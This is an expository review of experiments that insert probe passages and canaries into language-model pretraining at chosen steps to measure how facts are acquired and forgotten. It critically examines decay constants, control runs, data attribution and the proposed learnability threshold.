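# Injecting probe facts at chosen pretraining steps to measure acquisition and forgetting

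## What is inserted, what is measured and what "when" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, a long first phase in which a training program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of documents. In an injection experiment, researchers add a short text that the model has never trained on to the pretraining data at a chosen moment, and measure how well the model predicts it from then on. Some researchers do this to learn how models pick up facts, and others to learn how much private or copyrighted text a finished model retains. Both groups have arrived at much the same method.

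The measurements are also relevant to the harder question of what in training caused a finished model's behaviour. Several methods attribute a behaviour to data from around a particular training step. Such an attribution is hard to judge without knowing how long the effect of a single text lasts, and it is ambiguous without a definition of "when".

### Steps, schedules and checkpoints

Pretraining runs in steps. At each step the program takes a batch of text, scores the model's predictions on it, and works out the gradient, which gives the change in the error for a small change in each weight. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error:

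new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient averaged over the batch

The 7-billion-weight model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, trains on batches of 512 sequences, or 4,194,304 tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints from Olmo 3's first training stage up to step 1,413,814, or just under six trillion tokens at that batch size. A 500-token probe is about 1/8,000 of one batch.

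The learning rate changes during training according to a schedule. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained small models of 124 million weights with a typical schedule, in which the rate rose to its peak by step 200, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak by the end of the 9,536 steps. The same page will therefore usually move the weights further at step 200 than at step 9,000, which complicates nearly every comparison between early and late data.

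A batch also keeps affecting the model after its own step. Most training programs use momentum, so each update follows a running average of recent gradients rather than only the latest one. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, injected invented facts into partly trained OLMo models (an earlier generation of the same family) and found that the likelihood of a fact kept rising for several steps after the injection. With their momentum setting of 0.9, a gradient's weight in the average falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of its initial value after 50 steps. They therefore take the highest likelihood within 50 steps of the injection as the peak.

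Developers periodically save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Researchers working from released checkpoints can tell only that a change happened between two of them. For the widely studied Pythia models, that interval is 1,000 steps through most of training.

Researchers usually measure the probe's log-likelihood at each checkpoint. The model assigns each token of the probe a probability given the tokens before it, and the log-likelihood is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A single exposure often raises the average by about 0.04 nats per token, which means the typical token has become about 4% more probable. That is far too little to change what the model writes, so researchers prefer log-likelihood to asking the model questions.

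### A new text at a known step

If the model has already trained on the probe, or on a close copy, nobody can tell what the injection added. The oldest remedy is to use a random probe. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) inserted random strings, which they called canaries, into training data to test whether a model would leak secrets such as credit card numbers. One canary read "The random number is 281265017". Knowledge of English doesn't help a model predict those nine digits, so if it assigns them a higher probability than other random digits, the insertion must be the cause.

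To measure the preference, Carlini and colleagues ranked the canary by likelihood among all the strings they could have inserted in its place, and defined its exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the inserted string)

With a billion possible numbers, the maximum exposure is about 30, and a string the model has never trained on has a median exposure of 1. In a small character-level model trained on financial news, the inserted number ranked first among the billion. Most of the next-ranked numbers differed from it by one or two digits.

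Carlini and colleagues also measured exposure during training. They turned off data shuffling so that the canary came near the start of every pass, and estimated its exposure after each batch. Exposure jumped at the batch containing the canary, then generally drifted down until the next pass. After three passes it was 8. This rise and fall is an early forgetting curve, although they were studying memorisation and did not pursue the decay. Exposure is still in use, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to canaries in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining.

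Random strings look nothing like the facts a model is supposed to learn, so researchers have turned to invented but readable text. Chang and colleagues used passages about fictional entities, including a government of Mars. Such text needs checking, since an invented name may turn out to exist. Speck and Shepard searched their 2.5 billion training tokens and found no mention of Gizmo Harrington, the made-up subject of one of their passages, and four mentions of Jimmie Nicol, the real subject of another.

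Researchers need to know the injection step because it determines the learning rate at exposure and the amount of training that follows. They generally substitute the probe for other text of the same length to keep the number and size of the batches unchanged.

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained two models, one on ordinary data and the other on the same data plus a set of probes, then continued training both on ordinary data alone. In their INJECT variant, the probes enter at one exact step. An example counts as forgotten after k steps if an attacker can no longer tell, beyond a chosen success rate, whether the model trained on it. For a language model of 110 million weights, they injected one batch of 4,096 random-token canaries, repeating some up to 100 times. Exposure rose to about 2 and returned to the chance level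 of 1 within 10,000 steps. In a speech model, the exposure of canaries repeated 20 times fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after their removal. In an image model, examples injected just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate faded more slowly than those injected just after it, because the later updates were too small to overwrite them quickly.

In one of their side results, an attacker who knew the exact order of the batches could replay the whole training of a small image classifier with and without the probes. This attacker still identified examples from the fifth pass with 97% accuracy after 95 passes. Whether a probe counts as forgotten therefore depends on the test. The probe had left a permanent difference in the weights, but an attacker without the batch order could no longer detect it.

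### Three kinds of control

Every measurement needs a baseline, because a text can become more likely for reasons unrelated to its injection. The model gets better at English in general, and later batches may cover the same topic. Some texts are also easier to predict than others. Carlini and colleagues remark that any decent model should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

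The cheapest comparison is with the model's own state just before the injection. Chang and colleagues define what amounts to the retained fraction this way. Writing ℓ for the log-likelihood of the tested words, the fraction left t steps after the peak is

[ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

The retained fraction equals 1 at the peak and 0 once the words are no more likely than before the injection. Computing it takes only one run, but the formula counts every later change in the words' probability as an effect of the injection. If the model would have improved on them anyway, the retained fraction comes out too high. This error is probably small over a few hundred steps, but it may not be over a large part of a run.

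Held-out text of the same kind can absorb that general improvement. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, borrowed a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the trained texts since just before training on them) − (change in the held-out texts over the same steps)

The trained and held-out texts need not be equally difficult. The method assumes only that the model's average performance on both groups would have changed by the same amount if it had trained on neither, which is a weaker assumption than that both come from the same distribution. The method works on ordinary training data without injection, and Lesci and colleagues applied it to Pythia's public checkpoints with about 14,300 trained sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. It estimates the average effect for a group of texts but not the effect for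 any single text, because the held-out texts are a valid comparison only on average.

The natural way to measure the effect of one particular text is to compare against a control run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, but no probe. This requires a second training run, so the cleanest examples are small. Speck and Shepard trained 32 models, one for each combination of four conditions and eight random seeds. The four models that shared a seed were identical to the last bit up to step 199. At step 200, three of them received a 194-token passage in one of the batch's 256 rows (fluent text about Harrington, fluent text about Nicol, or random characters). The fourth, the twin, received the original row.

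Fifty steps later the two fluent passages had gained 0.039 and 0.044 nats, and both gains appeared in all eight seeds. At the end of training Speck and Shepard could not detect a gain for either passage. The evidence for complete forgetting is stronger for the Harrington passage, where they would probably have detected any gain above 0.025 nats. For the Nicol passage the detection limit was 0.079 nats, so the whole original gain could have remained undetected.

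Speck and Shepard got these figures by comparing the two injected models with each other, on the passage that one had trained on and the other had not. They did not compare each model with its twin, because two runs that differ in one row drift apart, and the drift affects all sorts of text. By the last step, one group of injected models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage that neither had trained on, more than either passage had gained fifty steps after injection. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) compared a modified OLMo 2 run with the developer's own run and likewise found that documents absent from both had become more likely. A control run is the closest thing to a true counterfactual, but the two runs must also be compared on text that neither has seen, to measure this drift.

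The difference in weights grew as the difference in likelihoods shrank. Fifty steps after the injection, the distance between the weights of a model trained with the Harrington passage and those of its twin was 1.4 units. By the end of the run it was 237, and it was about the same when the row held random characters instead. The injection had changed the course of training without leaving a detectable record of what the passage contained. A forgetting curve describes that record but doesn't show how the weights diverged.

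### From probes to attribution

Data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the training data behind it. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object that papers often confuse two versions of this task. One is to estimate what would happen if we left an example out, reshuffled the rest and trained again. The other is to determine how the example affected the particular model produced by the actual run.

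Only trajectory attribution can link an example's influence to a particular training step. Influence functions, the best-known family of estimates, work from the finished weights. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that they therefore give two copies of an example the same score, wherever in the run each copy appeared. Trajectory attribution uses the sequence of updates, so it can score each appearance separately. It usually estimates the step-specific removal effect, which is the change in the final model if one example had been missing from one step while all later data stayed the same.

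That last condition is a choice. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) argues that an attribution question is incomplete unless it specifies what to perturb, what happens to the data afterwards, and what to measure at the end. The perturbation cannot affect later data in pretraining on a fixed corpus, but it can in reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions produce its next training data, and the answer may even change sign.

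### Three questions in one word

The question "When was this behaviour caused?" can mean "At which step did the measure improve?", which saved checkpoints are enough to answer. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) dates the emergence of skills this way, using checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart. Such a date shows when the measure improved but not what caused the improvement, because it involves no counterfactual.

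"When" can also mean the single step whose removal would most change the final model. This uses the step-specific removal effect again, and Speck and Shepard's passages show how much the answer can differ from the date of improvement. The gain came right after step 200, but removing that step's passage made no difference that they could detect in how the final model did on the passage.

"When" can also mean the span of training during which the absence of the relevant data would matter most. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) tests a version of this by leaving out a whole training stage and resuming with the next stage from the checkpoint before the gap. In general, adding up the effects of single removals does not give the effect of removing a whole span. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text on quantum computing, whose influence shrinks if similar texts follow, because these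 teach much the same thing. The model can still learn most of the material if any one of these texts is removed, but not if all of them are.

An invented example separates the three. A run lasts 10,000 steps. The sentence "The ferry to Norrholm leaves from Aske pier" occurs at step 1,000 and again at step 9,000, and the measure is the log-likelihood of "Aske". Between steps 4,000 and 5,999 the data also contains 200 ordinary pages about harbours on that coast, which mention Aske pier but never this ferry. At step 1,000 the learning rate is high and the measure leaps from −6.0 to −4.0 nats, then sinks back to −5.4 over the following 8,000 steps. The second occurrence lifts it to −4.2, and a little of that fades before the end. Retraining with some of the text swapped for neutral material gives these results:

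| Run | Final log-likelihood of "Aske" (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | −4.4 |
| Sentence removed at step 1,000 | −4.5 |
| Sentence removed at step 9,000 | −5.4 |
| Harbour pages removed, steps 4,000 to 5,999 | −5.8 |

The measure improved most at step 1,000, but removing step 9,000 does more damage to the final model than removing any other single step. Among spans of 2,000 steps, removing steps 4,000 to 5,999 does the most damage, even though the sentence never occurs there and removing any one page from that span would worsen the measure by less than 0.01 nats. Which span matters most therefore depends on the length considered, so a claim about a span means little unless it states the length.

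## Fictional facts injected into OLMo checkpoints

Chang and colleagues resumed the pretraining of OLMo models from saved checkpoints, inserted made-up facts into chosen batches, including those about the invented government of Mars, and recorded the likelihood of the facts after every update. Most later work with probe facts has followed this pattern. They would have missed most of what they found if they had only compared checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, because the largest changes happen within a few dozen steps of an exposure.

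### Passages and test sentences

GPT-4 wrote the 120 passages. Each prompt contained a short description of something real from a Wikipedia-based dataset and asked for more than twenty sentences about an invented counterpart. Every sentence had to begin and end with a named entity, so that its last words could serve as a prediction target. In the passage about Mars, a prime minister named Zorgon and a deputy named Calidus devolve power to fifty provinces, open embassies on two moons of Jupiter and sign a pact with one of the moons.

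Each passage has 15 test sentences, which Chang and colleagues call "probes", for a total of 1,800. The model receives the beginning of each sentence and is scored on the log-likelihood it assigns to the ending. Five of the 15 copy a sentence from the passage, such as the one in which Mars "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership", where the ending is the last two words. Five more are paraphrases with the same endings. The other five are meant to require the model to combine information from several sentences of the passage.

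Gains on the combination sentences, which GPT-4 both wrote and vetted, are weak evidence of inference because the sentences vary in how much they require a model to combine facts. In one, the target is Deimos, the moon with which Mars made a historic agreement. The passage spreads this information over two sentences, but a model could narrow the answer to two candidates just by knowing that the real Mars has only two moons. In another, the target is the embassies on Ganymede and Callisto, which the passage states outright in a single sentence.

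### Continuing OLMo's own training

The experimenters had almost no alternative to OLMo. Resuming a training run faithfully requires the model's weights, the optimizer's state, and the exact order of the data. In *Studying how models learn* (2025), an article from OLMo's developer, Ai2, experimenter Minjoon Seo says that the makers of other good open-weight models release neither their data nor their intermediate checkpoints.

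Chang and colleagues resumed training the 7-billion-parameter model from steps 40,000, 113,000 and 339,000, when it had trained on 177 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They resumed training a 1-billion-parameter model at nearly the same token counts. Each batch held 2,048 rows of 2,048 tokens. They put each passage at the front of a row and cut the same number of tokens from the row's end.

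Forty of the passages appeared in the training data ten times as identical copies, once every 100 steps from step 0 to step 900. Another forty appeared on the same schedule but in different wordings, using nine paraphrases of each passage written by GPT-4. The last forty appeared once, at step 0. From step 1,000, the models trained for 1,500 more steps on ordinary text from a part of OLMo's data that none of the checkpoints had reached.

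Each condition used a different set of forty passages, so some of the difference in results between identical copies and paraphrases could come from the passages themselves. Chang and colleagues also had no control run and no similar passages held out of training. All 120 passages are in GPT-4's encyclopaedic style, so if the model got better at predicting that style, the improvement would count as learning the facts.

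### Effectivity and retainability

Chang and colleagues call the peak within 50 steps of an exposure the local acquisition maximum. The window allows for momentum, and with an optimizer that had none, a single step would be enough. They then define two measures. With ℓ again for the log-likelihood of the target, effectivity is the gain from a single exposure:

effectivity = ℓ(maximum after the exposure) − ℓ(just before the exposure)

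Retainability extends the retained fraction to repeated exposures. It is measured from the peak after the last exposure, with the likelihood before the first exposure as the baseline. The denominator is therefore the total gain built up over ten exposures, including whatever remains of the gains from the early ones.

Taking the highest of 50 readings biases effectivity upward. The likelihood of any sentence fluctuates from step to step as the batches change, so even a passage that taught the model nothing would usually show a positive effectivity. The measured peak is also a little too high, so part of the first drop after it comes from this fluctuation rather than forgetting. Averaging over the 200 sentences for each condition and depth doesn't remove the bias, because the maximum is taken separately for each sentence. A control run would show how large the bias is. It probably matters most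 for the combination sentences, which have the smallest real gains.

Retainability is also unreliable when the model barely learned a sentence, because the denominator is then close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. Chang and colleagues discard the resulting outliers with a standard rule based on the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values), so their averages over-represent facts that the model learned.

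### What an exposure does

The likelihood of a fact rose sharply after each exposure, then fell until the next one, but not all the way back to its earlier level. Chang and colleagues saw this at all three depths, and they conclude that a model acquires a fact by accumulating many small gains, each of which partly fades. The first exposure produced the largest gain, and the next nine produced roughly equal gains.

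Gains were largest for exact sentences and smallest for combination sentences. When the wording of the passages varied, the gap between exact sentences and paraphrases almost disappeared, as one would expect if the model was no longer being trained repeatedly on one wording.

The 7-billion-weight model gained more from an exposure than the 1-billion-weight model, even when both had the same initial learning rate. The larger model's three checkpoints, taken at different stages of pretraining, gained about equally from each exposure, even when all three trained at the same constant learning rate. Other studies disagree about whether later checkpoints learn faster. Chang and colleagues infer that a larger corpus helps by exposing the model to more facts more often, not by making it learn them faster.

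The smaller model's earliest checkpoint behaved erratically. Its forgetting curves fitted a straight line so badly that Chang and colleagues left out nearly all of its decay figures.

### A straight line against the logarithm of time

After the last exposure, the average retained fraction falls in nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps. The line accounts for more than 80% of the variance for exact sentences and paraphrases, and more than 65% for combination sentences. Its slope is the decay constant a:

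fall in retained fraction between steps t₁ and t₂ = a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The decay constant is thus the share of the peak gain that the model loses each time the number of steps since the peak grows tenfold. At 0.25 it loses a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. These are the values for the 7-billion-weight model:

| Injected text | Test sentence | 177 billion tokens | 500 billion | 1.5 trillion |
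|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical copies | Exact | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| | Paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | Combination | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Ten paraphrases | Exact | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| | Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| | Combination | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The learning-rate schedule explains the lower values for identical copies at the last checkpoint. The rate had fallen from 0.000280 at the first checkpoint to 0.000101 at the last, so each later update did less to disturb what the model had learned. In the runs with a constant rate, the decay constant for exact sentences instead rose slightly between those checkpoints, from 0.29 to 0.35.

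Chang and colleagues call this pattern a power law, which is confusing because the retained fraction they plot shrinks by a constant amount with every tenfold increase in steps. That is a logarithmic law, and the line reaches zero if it continues far enough. Under a power law, the fraction would shrink by a constant factor and never reach zero. In their conference abstract, they don't use the term and write only that models undergo forgetting.

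The phrase does fit the probability of the target words. Suppose that the peak gain is G nats and that the retained fraction after t steps is b − a log₁₀ t. The log-likelihood is then its old value plus G × (b − a log₁₀ t), and raising e to that power gives

probability of the target after t steps = constant × t^(−aG / 2.303)

where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of ten. This is a power law, but its exponent depends on how much the model gained in the first place, so facts with different gains have different exponents.

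### One curve in numbers

Chang and colleagues also extend each fitted line to the point where it reaches zero, and give the distance in "log(Tokens)" without naming the base. For ten identical copies, exact sentences and the first 7-billion-weight checkpoint, the value is 11.01. In base ten, this means 102 billion tokens, or about 24,400 steps at 4,194,304 tokens per batch. A natural logarithm would give about 60,000 tokens, roughly a seventieth of one batch, which can't be right because the gain was still visible more than a thousand batches later.

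The decay constant of 0.26 must be in base ten too. With that base the line starts from 1 about three and a half steps after the peak, close to where it should. With a natural logarithm it would be above 1 for the first 500 steps. The fitted line is therefore

retained fraction after t steps = 0.26 × log₁₀(24,400 / t)

The line gives 88% remaining after 10 steps, 62% after 100 and 36% after 1,000. It gives roughly 31% at the end of the run, about 1,600 steps after the last exposure. Extrapolated beyond the run, it would fall to 10% after 10,000 steps and to zero after 24,400.

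The 1-billion-parameter model had similar decay constants, but its lines were lower. At its middle checkpoint, the line for the same kind of copy and test sentence reaches zero at about 9,500 steps, compared with 25,000 for the larger model.

### Duplicates against paraphrases

One of the main conclusions is that models forget duplicated text faster, and that this helps explain why removing duplicates from training data produces better models. Identical copies at first raised the likelihood of all three kinds of test sentence more than paraphrased passages did, but the likelihoods were similar by about step 2,000.

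The decay constants only partly support this conclusion. In the main experiment with the larger model, paraphrased passages have the lower constant in seven of nine comparisons, and the two are equal in one. In the runs with 128 rows per batch and each checkpoint's own initial learning rate, paraphrased passages have the lower constant in only one of nine comparisons, an equal one in four and the higher one in four. The 1-billion-parameter model also gives mixed results. Chang and colleagues report uncertainties of about 0.002 for these constants, which is far too small to cover the variation between sets of passages or between repeated runs, so the experiment doesn't establish whether a difference of 0.04 is real.

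Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied when paraphrasing helps in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*. They inserted recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports into the training of OLMo 2 models at 100 consecutive steps, either repeating the original wording or rotating through the original and nine paraphrases. At a batch size of 64, the 7-billion-parameter model improved for about 20 repetitions of the original, then began to overfit and got sharply worse at questions that require inference. With paraphrases, it kept improving until about the 40th exposure.

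Larger batches removed most of this difference. With 256 rows per batch, the original wording did nearly as well as paraphrases on the inference questions, and slightly better on recall of stated facts in two of the model sizes. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because a large batch contains more ordinary text, which limits overfitting as varied wording does. They also resumed OLMo 2's pretraining with 1,024 rows per batch, the closest of their runs to Chang and colleagues' set-up, and found no consistent benefit from paraphrases. Adding versions of the documents rewritten as textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages did help in that run, raising multiple-choice accuracy on inference from 41.7% with paraphrases alone to 49.2%.

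This partly explains an apparent conflict between earlier results. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that paraphrasing made invented biographies far easier to recall, but they used batches of 96 rows, whereas Chang and colleagues used 2,048. Batch size can't be the only factor, because paraphrases did not slow forgetting in Chang and colleagues' own runs with 128 rows. But those runs used only ten exposures, spaced 100 steps apart, and the overfitting that paraphrases prevented in the later experiment began only after about twenty consecutive exposures.

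### A smaller batch

Chang and colleagues ran the 128-row experiment to find out whether large batches help a model keep facts. A passage in a batch of 128 rows has sixteen times the weight in the average gradient that it has in a batch of 2,048, and the gain from an exposure was accordingly larger. For most combinations of checkpoint and test sentence it also faded faster. The figures below are for identical copies and exact sentences in the 7-billion-weight model, with the zero points converted from logarithms:

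| Checkpoint | Rows per batch | Decay constant | Line reaches zero, tokens | Line reaches zero, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 billion tokens | 2,048 | 0.26 | 102 billion | 24,400 |
| | 128 | 0.26 | 8.7 billion | 33,200 |
| 500 billion tokens | 2,048 | 0.25 | 105 billion | 25,000 |
| | 128 | 0.31 | 2.8 billion | 10,800 |
| 1.5 trillion tokens | 2,048 | 0.20 | 389 billion | 92,800 |
| | 128 | 0.30 | 4.2 billion | 15,900 |

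Chang and colleagues stress that the zero point comes dozens of times sooner with the small batch. Measured in tokens, this is true at the later two checkpoints, but a factor of sixteen arises simply because each small-batch step uses a sixteenth as much text. Measured in steps, the effect of batch size is much smaller and inconsistent in direction. The gain lasts longer with the small batch at the first checkpoint, but only a half to a sixth as long at the other two. Tokens are arguably the right unit for estimating how often a fact has to occur in a corpus, but steps are better for measuring how much each update erases.

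The comparison is also weaker because Chang and colleagues reset the optimizer's internal state in the 128-row runs, which made the first steps unstable, but restored it in the main experiment. The clearest change is in the combination sentences, whose decay constants rose from 0.14–0.20 to 0.25–0.27.

### The learnability threshold

If the gain from an exposure eventually disappears, a model might never learn a very rare fact, because it would lose the gain from each occurrence before the next. Chang and colleagues therefore propose a "learnability threshold", an interval between occurrences beyond which a model cannot learn a fact however long it trains. They offer it as an explanation of why language models do badly on obscure facts, and they use the points where the fitted lines reach zero to suggest how long the interval might be.

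Chang and colleagues note in a footnote that the theoretical threshold may differ from the estimated zero points, which come from a controlled injection. They add that it probably varies between facts, depending for example on how many related or conflicting facts the corpus contains. Ai2 omits this caveat when it retells the idea, and says that popular facts cross the threshold because the model encounters them enough times. In Chang and colleagues' account, the threshold is a maximum interval between exposures rather than a minimum number of exposures.

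The zero points lie far beyond the data. In the worked example, the measurements cover 1,600 steps and the fitted line reaches zero at 24,400, about fifteen times as far out. For exact sentences after ten paraphrases, the last checkpoint's line reaches zero only at about 274,000 steps. The fits assume that forgetting continues at the rate of the first 1,600 steps, but the learning rate would fall considerably over that many steps. The lower decay constants at the last checkpoint are another reason to doubt this assumption.

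The extrapolation depends as much on the choice of curve as on the distance. A true power law drawn through the worked line's values at 100 and 1,600 steps never differs from the line by more than about 0.03 between those points, which would be hard to detect. At 24,400 steps, where the straight line has reached zero, the power law still leaves 15% of the gain. The power law fits the first few dozen steps badly (it gives more than 100% after ten steps), so the straight line is the better summary of the whole measured range. It may not hold beyond that range, and Banaei and colleagues found up to 21% of the peak gain left from single early exposures at the end of a stage of 23,852 updates.

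The fits also don't cover isolated exposures, which are what matter for a threshold for rare facts. Chang and colleagues report decay constants only for passages that the model had been trained on ten times within 900 steps. By the last of these exposures, much of the decay in the gains from the first few had already happened. The gain from an isolated exposure might well fade faster.

Earlier evidence that forgetting levels off comes from *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022), which Chang and colleagues cite for the claim that models forget exponentially. Tirumala and colleagues trained models once on a held-out batch, then returned to the ordinary data. The share of the batch's words that the model predicted exactly fell quickly at first, then settled at a floor, which was higher for larger models. The floor does not necessarily contradict a line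 that runs down to zero, because a model predicts many words correctly in text it has never trained on, and the floor may include nothing retained from the batch. Tirumala and colleagues also report cases in which the model kept losing confidence in the text after the share of correct words had stopped falling.

In the same experiments, Tirumala and colleagues also repeated the injection at different intervals. Changing the interval had only about a tenth as much effect on the floor as repeating the batch more often. This fits poorly with a theory in which the interval determines whether anything accumulates. However, they used a model with 125 million weights and trained it repeatedly on the same small corpus, which is far from the conditions of large-scale pretraining.

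Even if the straight line were exactly right, it would not produce a sharp threshold. Suppose that the gain from each exposure fades independently along the worked line, and that the gains add up. If a fact occurs every 24,400 steps, nothing is left of the gain by the next occurrence. If it occurs every 2,440 steps, part of the gain from each of nine earlier exposures is left, and these add up to about 0.9 of a single gain. A longer run doesn't raise this total, because exposures older than 24,400 steps contribute nothing. At one occurrence every 244 steps, the total levels off at about 11 single gains. Under these assumptions, every fact has a plateau that depends on how often it occurs, and whether the model can state the fact depends on whether the plateau is high enough. The plateau could be too low even for a fact that occurs much more often than every 24,400 steps.

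Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, directly tested whether a model can fail to learn facts that make up too little of its data. They trained Pythia models on invented biographies mixed with web text in varying proportions. A model with 410 million weights could complete almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, but it completed 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. A model with 70 million weights showed a similar jump. Longer training did not help at low proportions. When biographies made up 20% of the data, both models still completed almost none of the facts, even though the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens and the larger about 200 times.

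So some threshold exists, at least for small models with very many facts to store. It can't be the interval that Chang and colleagues estimated, because three thousand occurrences in 512 billion tokens is one every 170 million tokens, hundreds of times more frequent than the one every 102 billion in the worked example. Gu and colleagues attribute their jump to limited capacity. A small model lowers its total error most by using its capacity for web text, and the biographies become worth storing only above a certain share of the data. That share falls as the model grows, roughly as a power law. If that is right, how learnable a fact is depends on what else the model has to learn, and a forgetting curve for a single passage could not reveal this dependence.

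In natural text, frequency alone clearly doesn't decide whether a model learns or keeps a fact. *LMEnt* (2025), a study of how models learn facts about named entities, counts how often a subject and an answer occur together within intervals of 20,000 steps. The models learned 8% of facts with one to ten occurrences and lost 5.2% of those with more than a thousand. Neither figure rules out a threshold, since ten occurrences in 20,000 steps, or one every 2,000 steps on average, is well within most of the zero points that Chang and colleagues calculated.

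Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that they never tested what the models would write. This limitation affects their whole argument, which assumes that likelihood builds up until the fact becomes the model's answer. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which a model trained on newer facts could no longer produce older ones in answer to any test question. After training on repeated statements, such facts still had about 69% of their original gain in log-likelihood. In most failures, the model answered with the newest fact instead.

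## How the model's stage and the kind of text change learning and forgetting

Chang and colleagues found that OLMo gained about as much from an exposure late in pretraining as it did early on. In 2024, two other groups compared checkpoints. One found that later checkpoints of Pythia memorise text more readily, while the other found that later checkpoints of OLMo learn new facts less well. This disagreement matters for estimating when in training a model learned a behaviour. If readiness to learn changes during training, the same text seen at two different steps could have different lasting effects, even without forgetting.

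### Later checkpoints that memorise more

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, resumed training Pythia models from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. They inserted 256-token passages from news, code, papers and other pages published after 2020, when Pythia's training data ends, and checked that no passage overlapped with that data by more than 50 characters. Each passage appeared once in every 50,000 or every 10,000 training examples. Checkpoints of the same size trained on the same stretch of later data, with the same constant learning rate and optimizer state, so only the starting weights differed.

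The researchers measured memorisation by giving the model between 8 and 64 tokens of a passage and counting how many of the following tokens it reproduced exactly, taking the longest match from any starting point. Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches at both model sizes (160 million and 2.8 billion weights). The larger model also reproduced more after 20 exposures than the smaller one did after 40.

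This measure depends on how well the model predicts a passage after the exposures, not only on how much the exposures improved that prediction. A later checkpoint already predicts English better, so it needs a smaller gain to get a sentence exactly right. In one set of small models, the control run correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorised stretches without having trained on those stretches. A later checkpoint could therefore reproduce more text even if each exposure raised the text's log-likelihood by no more than it did at an earlier checkpoint.

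Huang and colleagues also injected shuffled copies of the passages. Models generally reproduced shorter stretches of shuffled text than of the originals, but perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood) fell faster for the shuffled passages they memorised. Shuffled text was therefore harder to learn by the first measure but easier by the second. As with the originals, later checkpoints reproduced more of the shuffled text than earlier ones did. Skill at predicting English should help little with shuffled text, so some of the later checkpoints' advantage probably comes from learning better.

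Huang and colleagues found that models learned little from a single exposure at any size they tried. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from step 80,000 at about twice its normal learning rate, with 128 rows per batch, and it reproduced at most about 12 tokens of a readable passage after one exposure. Pythia's normal batches have 1,024 rows, which would dilute the passage further. The finished model can recite some sequences that are rare in the Pile, its training corpus, but most of those they examined were templates, number sequences or variants of common texts. For some of these, a checkpoint from before the sequence appeared could already produce it or something close to it.

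*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed sampled sequences through the training of a 1-billion-weight Pythia model and found a lot of memorisation early in the run, so the evidence above does not imply that models do most of their memorising late.

### Later checkpoints that learn less

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, reused the fictional passages of Chang and colleagues in a different training setup. They trained OLMo checkpoints, taken from 16% of the way through pretraining up to the end, for 1,600 steps each on biomedical abstracts (about 210 million tokens). Seventy passages appeared ten times in different wordings, once every 160 steps, and sixty more appeared only once. They measured the relative improvement in the log-likelihood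 of the test sentences from the start to the end of the run.

In their main setting, with a peak learning rate of 0.0004, the improvement shrank from 25.2% at the earliest checkpoint of the 1-billion-weight model to 18.8% at the last. The 7-billion-weight model also got worse with stage. But the decline depends heavily on the learning rate:

| Peak learning rate | Step 118,000 | Step 369,000 | Step 554,000 | Step 738,000 |
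|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17.3% | 15.7% | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| 0.0004 | 25.2% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| 0.0001 | 21.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 22.6% |

Kim and colleagues describe later checkpoints as worse learners in every setting, but at the lowest of the three learning rates, the last checkpoint improved slightly more than the first, and more than it did at either higher rate. Pretraining had ended with the learning rate at its lowest, so restarting at 0.0004 was a large jump for this checkpoint. When they raised the batch size to 2,048 rows, the last checkpoint collapsed, which they attribute to too short a warm-up. Large updates therefore seem to cause much of the trouble with late checkpoints.

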